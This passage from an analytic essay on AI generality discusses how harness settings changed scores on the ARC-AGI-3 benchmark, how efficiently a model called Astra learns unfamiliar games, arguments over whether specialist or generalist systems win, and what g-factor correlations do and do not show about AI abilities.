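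OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already investigated why Sol did so badly. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. Sol still received a list of past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed long records, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model needed a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this analysis because it sells the interface it recommends for such tests, but ARC Prize found the same pattern when it ran Astra.

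These comparisons are about as close as anyone has come to testing whether fixed weights prevent learning. Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, but a fuller record of its history raised its score by 36 points at the highest effort and 80 points at low effort. Yamin and colleagues had seen something similar in their small grid world.

Astra also learned quickly. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has the mechanics right, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. In the Standard harness, Astra kept notes on the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans, in a shorthand it made up for each game. One note listed three changes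 to two coloured mechanisms, in the order they had to happen.

The action count doesn't measure what a player knew or had experienced before the game. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes both into account, and Astra was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. People also have a lifetime of experience, and the designers tried to build the games from only the most basic shared knowledge. So the results show that Astra can learn an unfamiliar game in few actions, but not how efficiently it acquired that ability.

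The games also don't test what Astra would remember a month later, because its notes last only for one environment. A model could get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 and still score 0 on memory storage in the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence. It points out that the games have fixed mechanics and goals and involve no chance, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. Even if Astra mastered a better collection of games, however large, it would still fail at a game adapted from Putnam's construction.

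### Specialists against generalists

Chess engines and AlphaFold fit the prediction that specialized systems will outperform general ones, but mathematics and programming fit it less well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and says that Astra also leads in software engineering. Astra browses the web and does office work as well. These are OpenAI's claims about its own product, but if they are even roughly right, one system can lead in several demanding subjects.

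Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that their prediction is about systems with equal resources. Suppose a laboratory trained two systems with the same computing power, one on mathematics alone and the other on mathematics and everything else. The other subjects might improve the second system's mathematics (positive transfer) or worsen it (negative transfer). A general model's mathematics score can't show which happened unless someone also trains a mathematics-only model with the same computing power for comparison.

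The small image-recognition experiments by Goldblum and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison. In these experiments, breadth reduced performance only slightly, but all the tasks were of the same kind.

Actual competitors seldom have equal resources. If breadth wastes 30 percent of a training budget, a generalist with 100 million dollars still gets 70 million dollars' worth of useful training, and a specialist with 10 million gets at most 10 million. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that markets, like natural selection, favour systems well matched to the tasks that matter. But customers with many different tasks can share the cost of one large general system, so the market may favour the generalist even where a specialist with the same budget would be better.

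They also say they accept Sutton's "bitter lesson", his 2019 observation that methods which scale with computing power tend to beat methods based on people's knowledge of a subject. In their view, designers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but the system will still gain from working only on proteins. That may be true, but it is a separate claim from Sutton's, and the success of the methods he favors doesn't support it.

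Goldfeder and colleagues make an exception for models that specialise internally, so it is hard to see what result could count against their view. They could describe any generalist model that succeeds as a team of specialists, and cite any that fails as proof that generality doesn't work.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a set-up called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. A general system thus produced specialised software when it needed it. ARC Prize cautions that its human testers had no such tools, so this shows what the model and its tools can do together. A general model could handle chess the same way, by running or writing an engine. The engine would still be a specialist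 and would still play better than the model does unaided.

Psychologists study generality through correlations between scores on different mental tests. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, and a single factor, known as g, summarises much of this pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that the debate about general AI has mostly gone on without this literature, which has its own definition of general intelligence. There is some evidence of a similar pattern in AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many abilities of these systems correlate strongly with the computing power used in their initial training.

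Such correlations count against the idea that a system must acquire each ability separately and at the expense of the others, but they show little about how able the systems are. Suppose three models score 10, 20 and 30 percent in mathematics and 5, 10 and 15 percent in history. The correlation is perfect and one factor explains all the differences, yet every model does poorly in both subjects. The analysis also misses any ability that every model lacks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score 0 on memory storage, so there is no difference for a factor to explain.

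Between 2023 and 2025, the scores for those two models improved on seven of the ten abilities, including by 7 points in reasoning and 6 in mathematics, but did not change for speed or either kind of long-term memory. Two models are far too few to determine how many factors there are.

A common factor also depends on which tests go into the analysis, and people wrote all of these tests about things that interest them. Much of a model's training text covers the same subjects, so more training could raise many scores together. If every possible target function were equally likely, a learner's success on ten tests would be no evidence about its success on an eleventh with new inputs.
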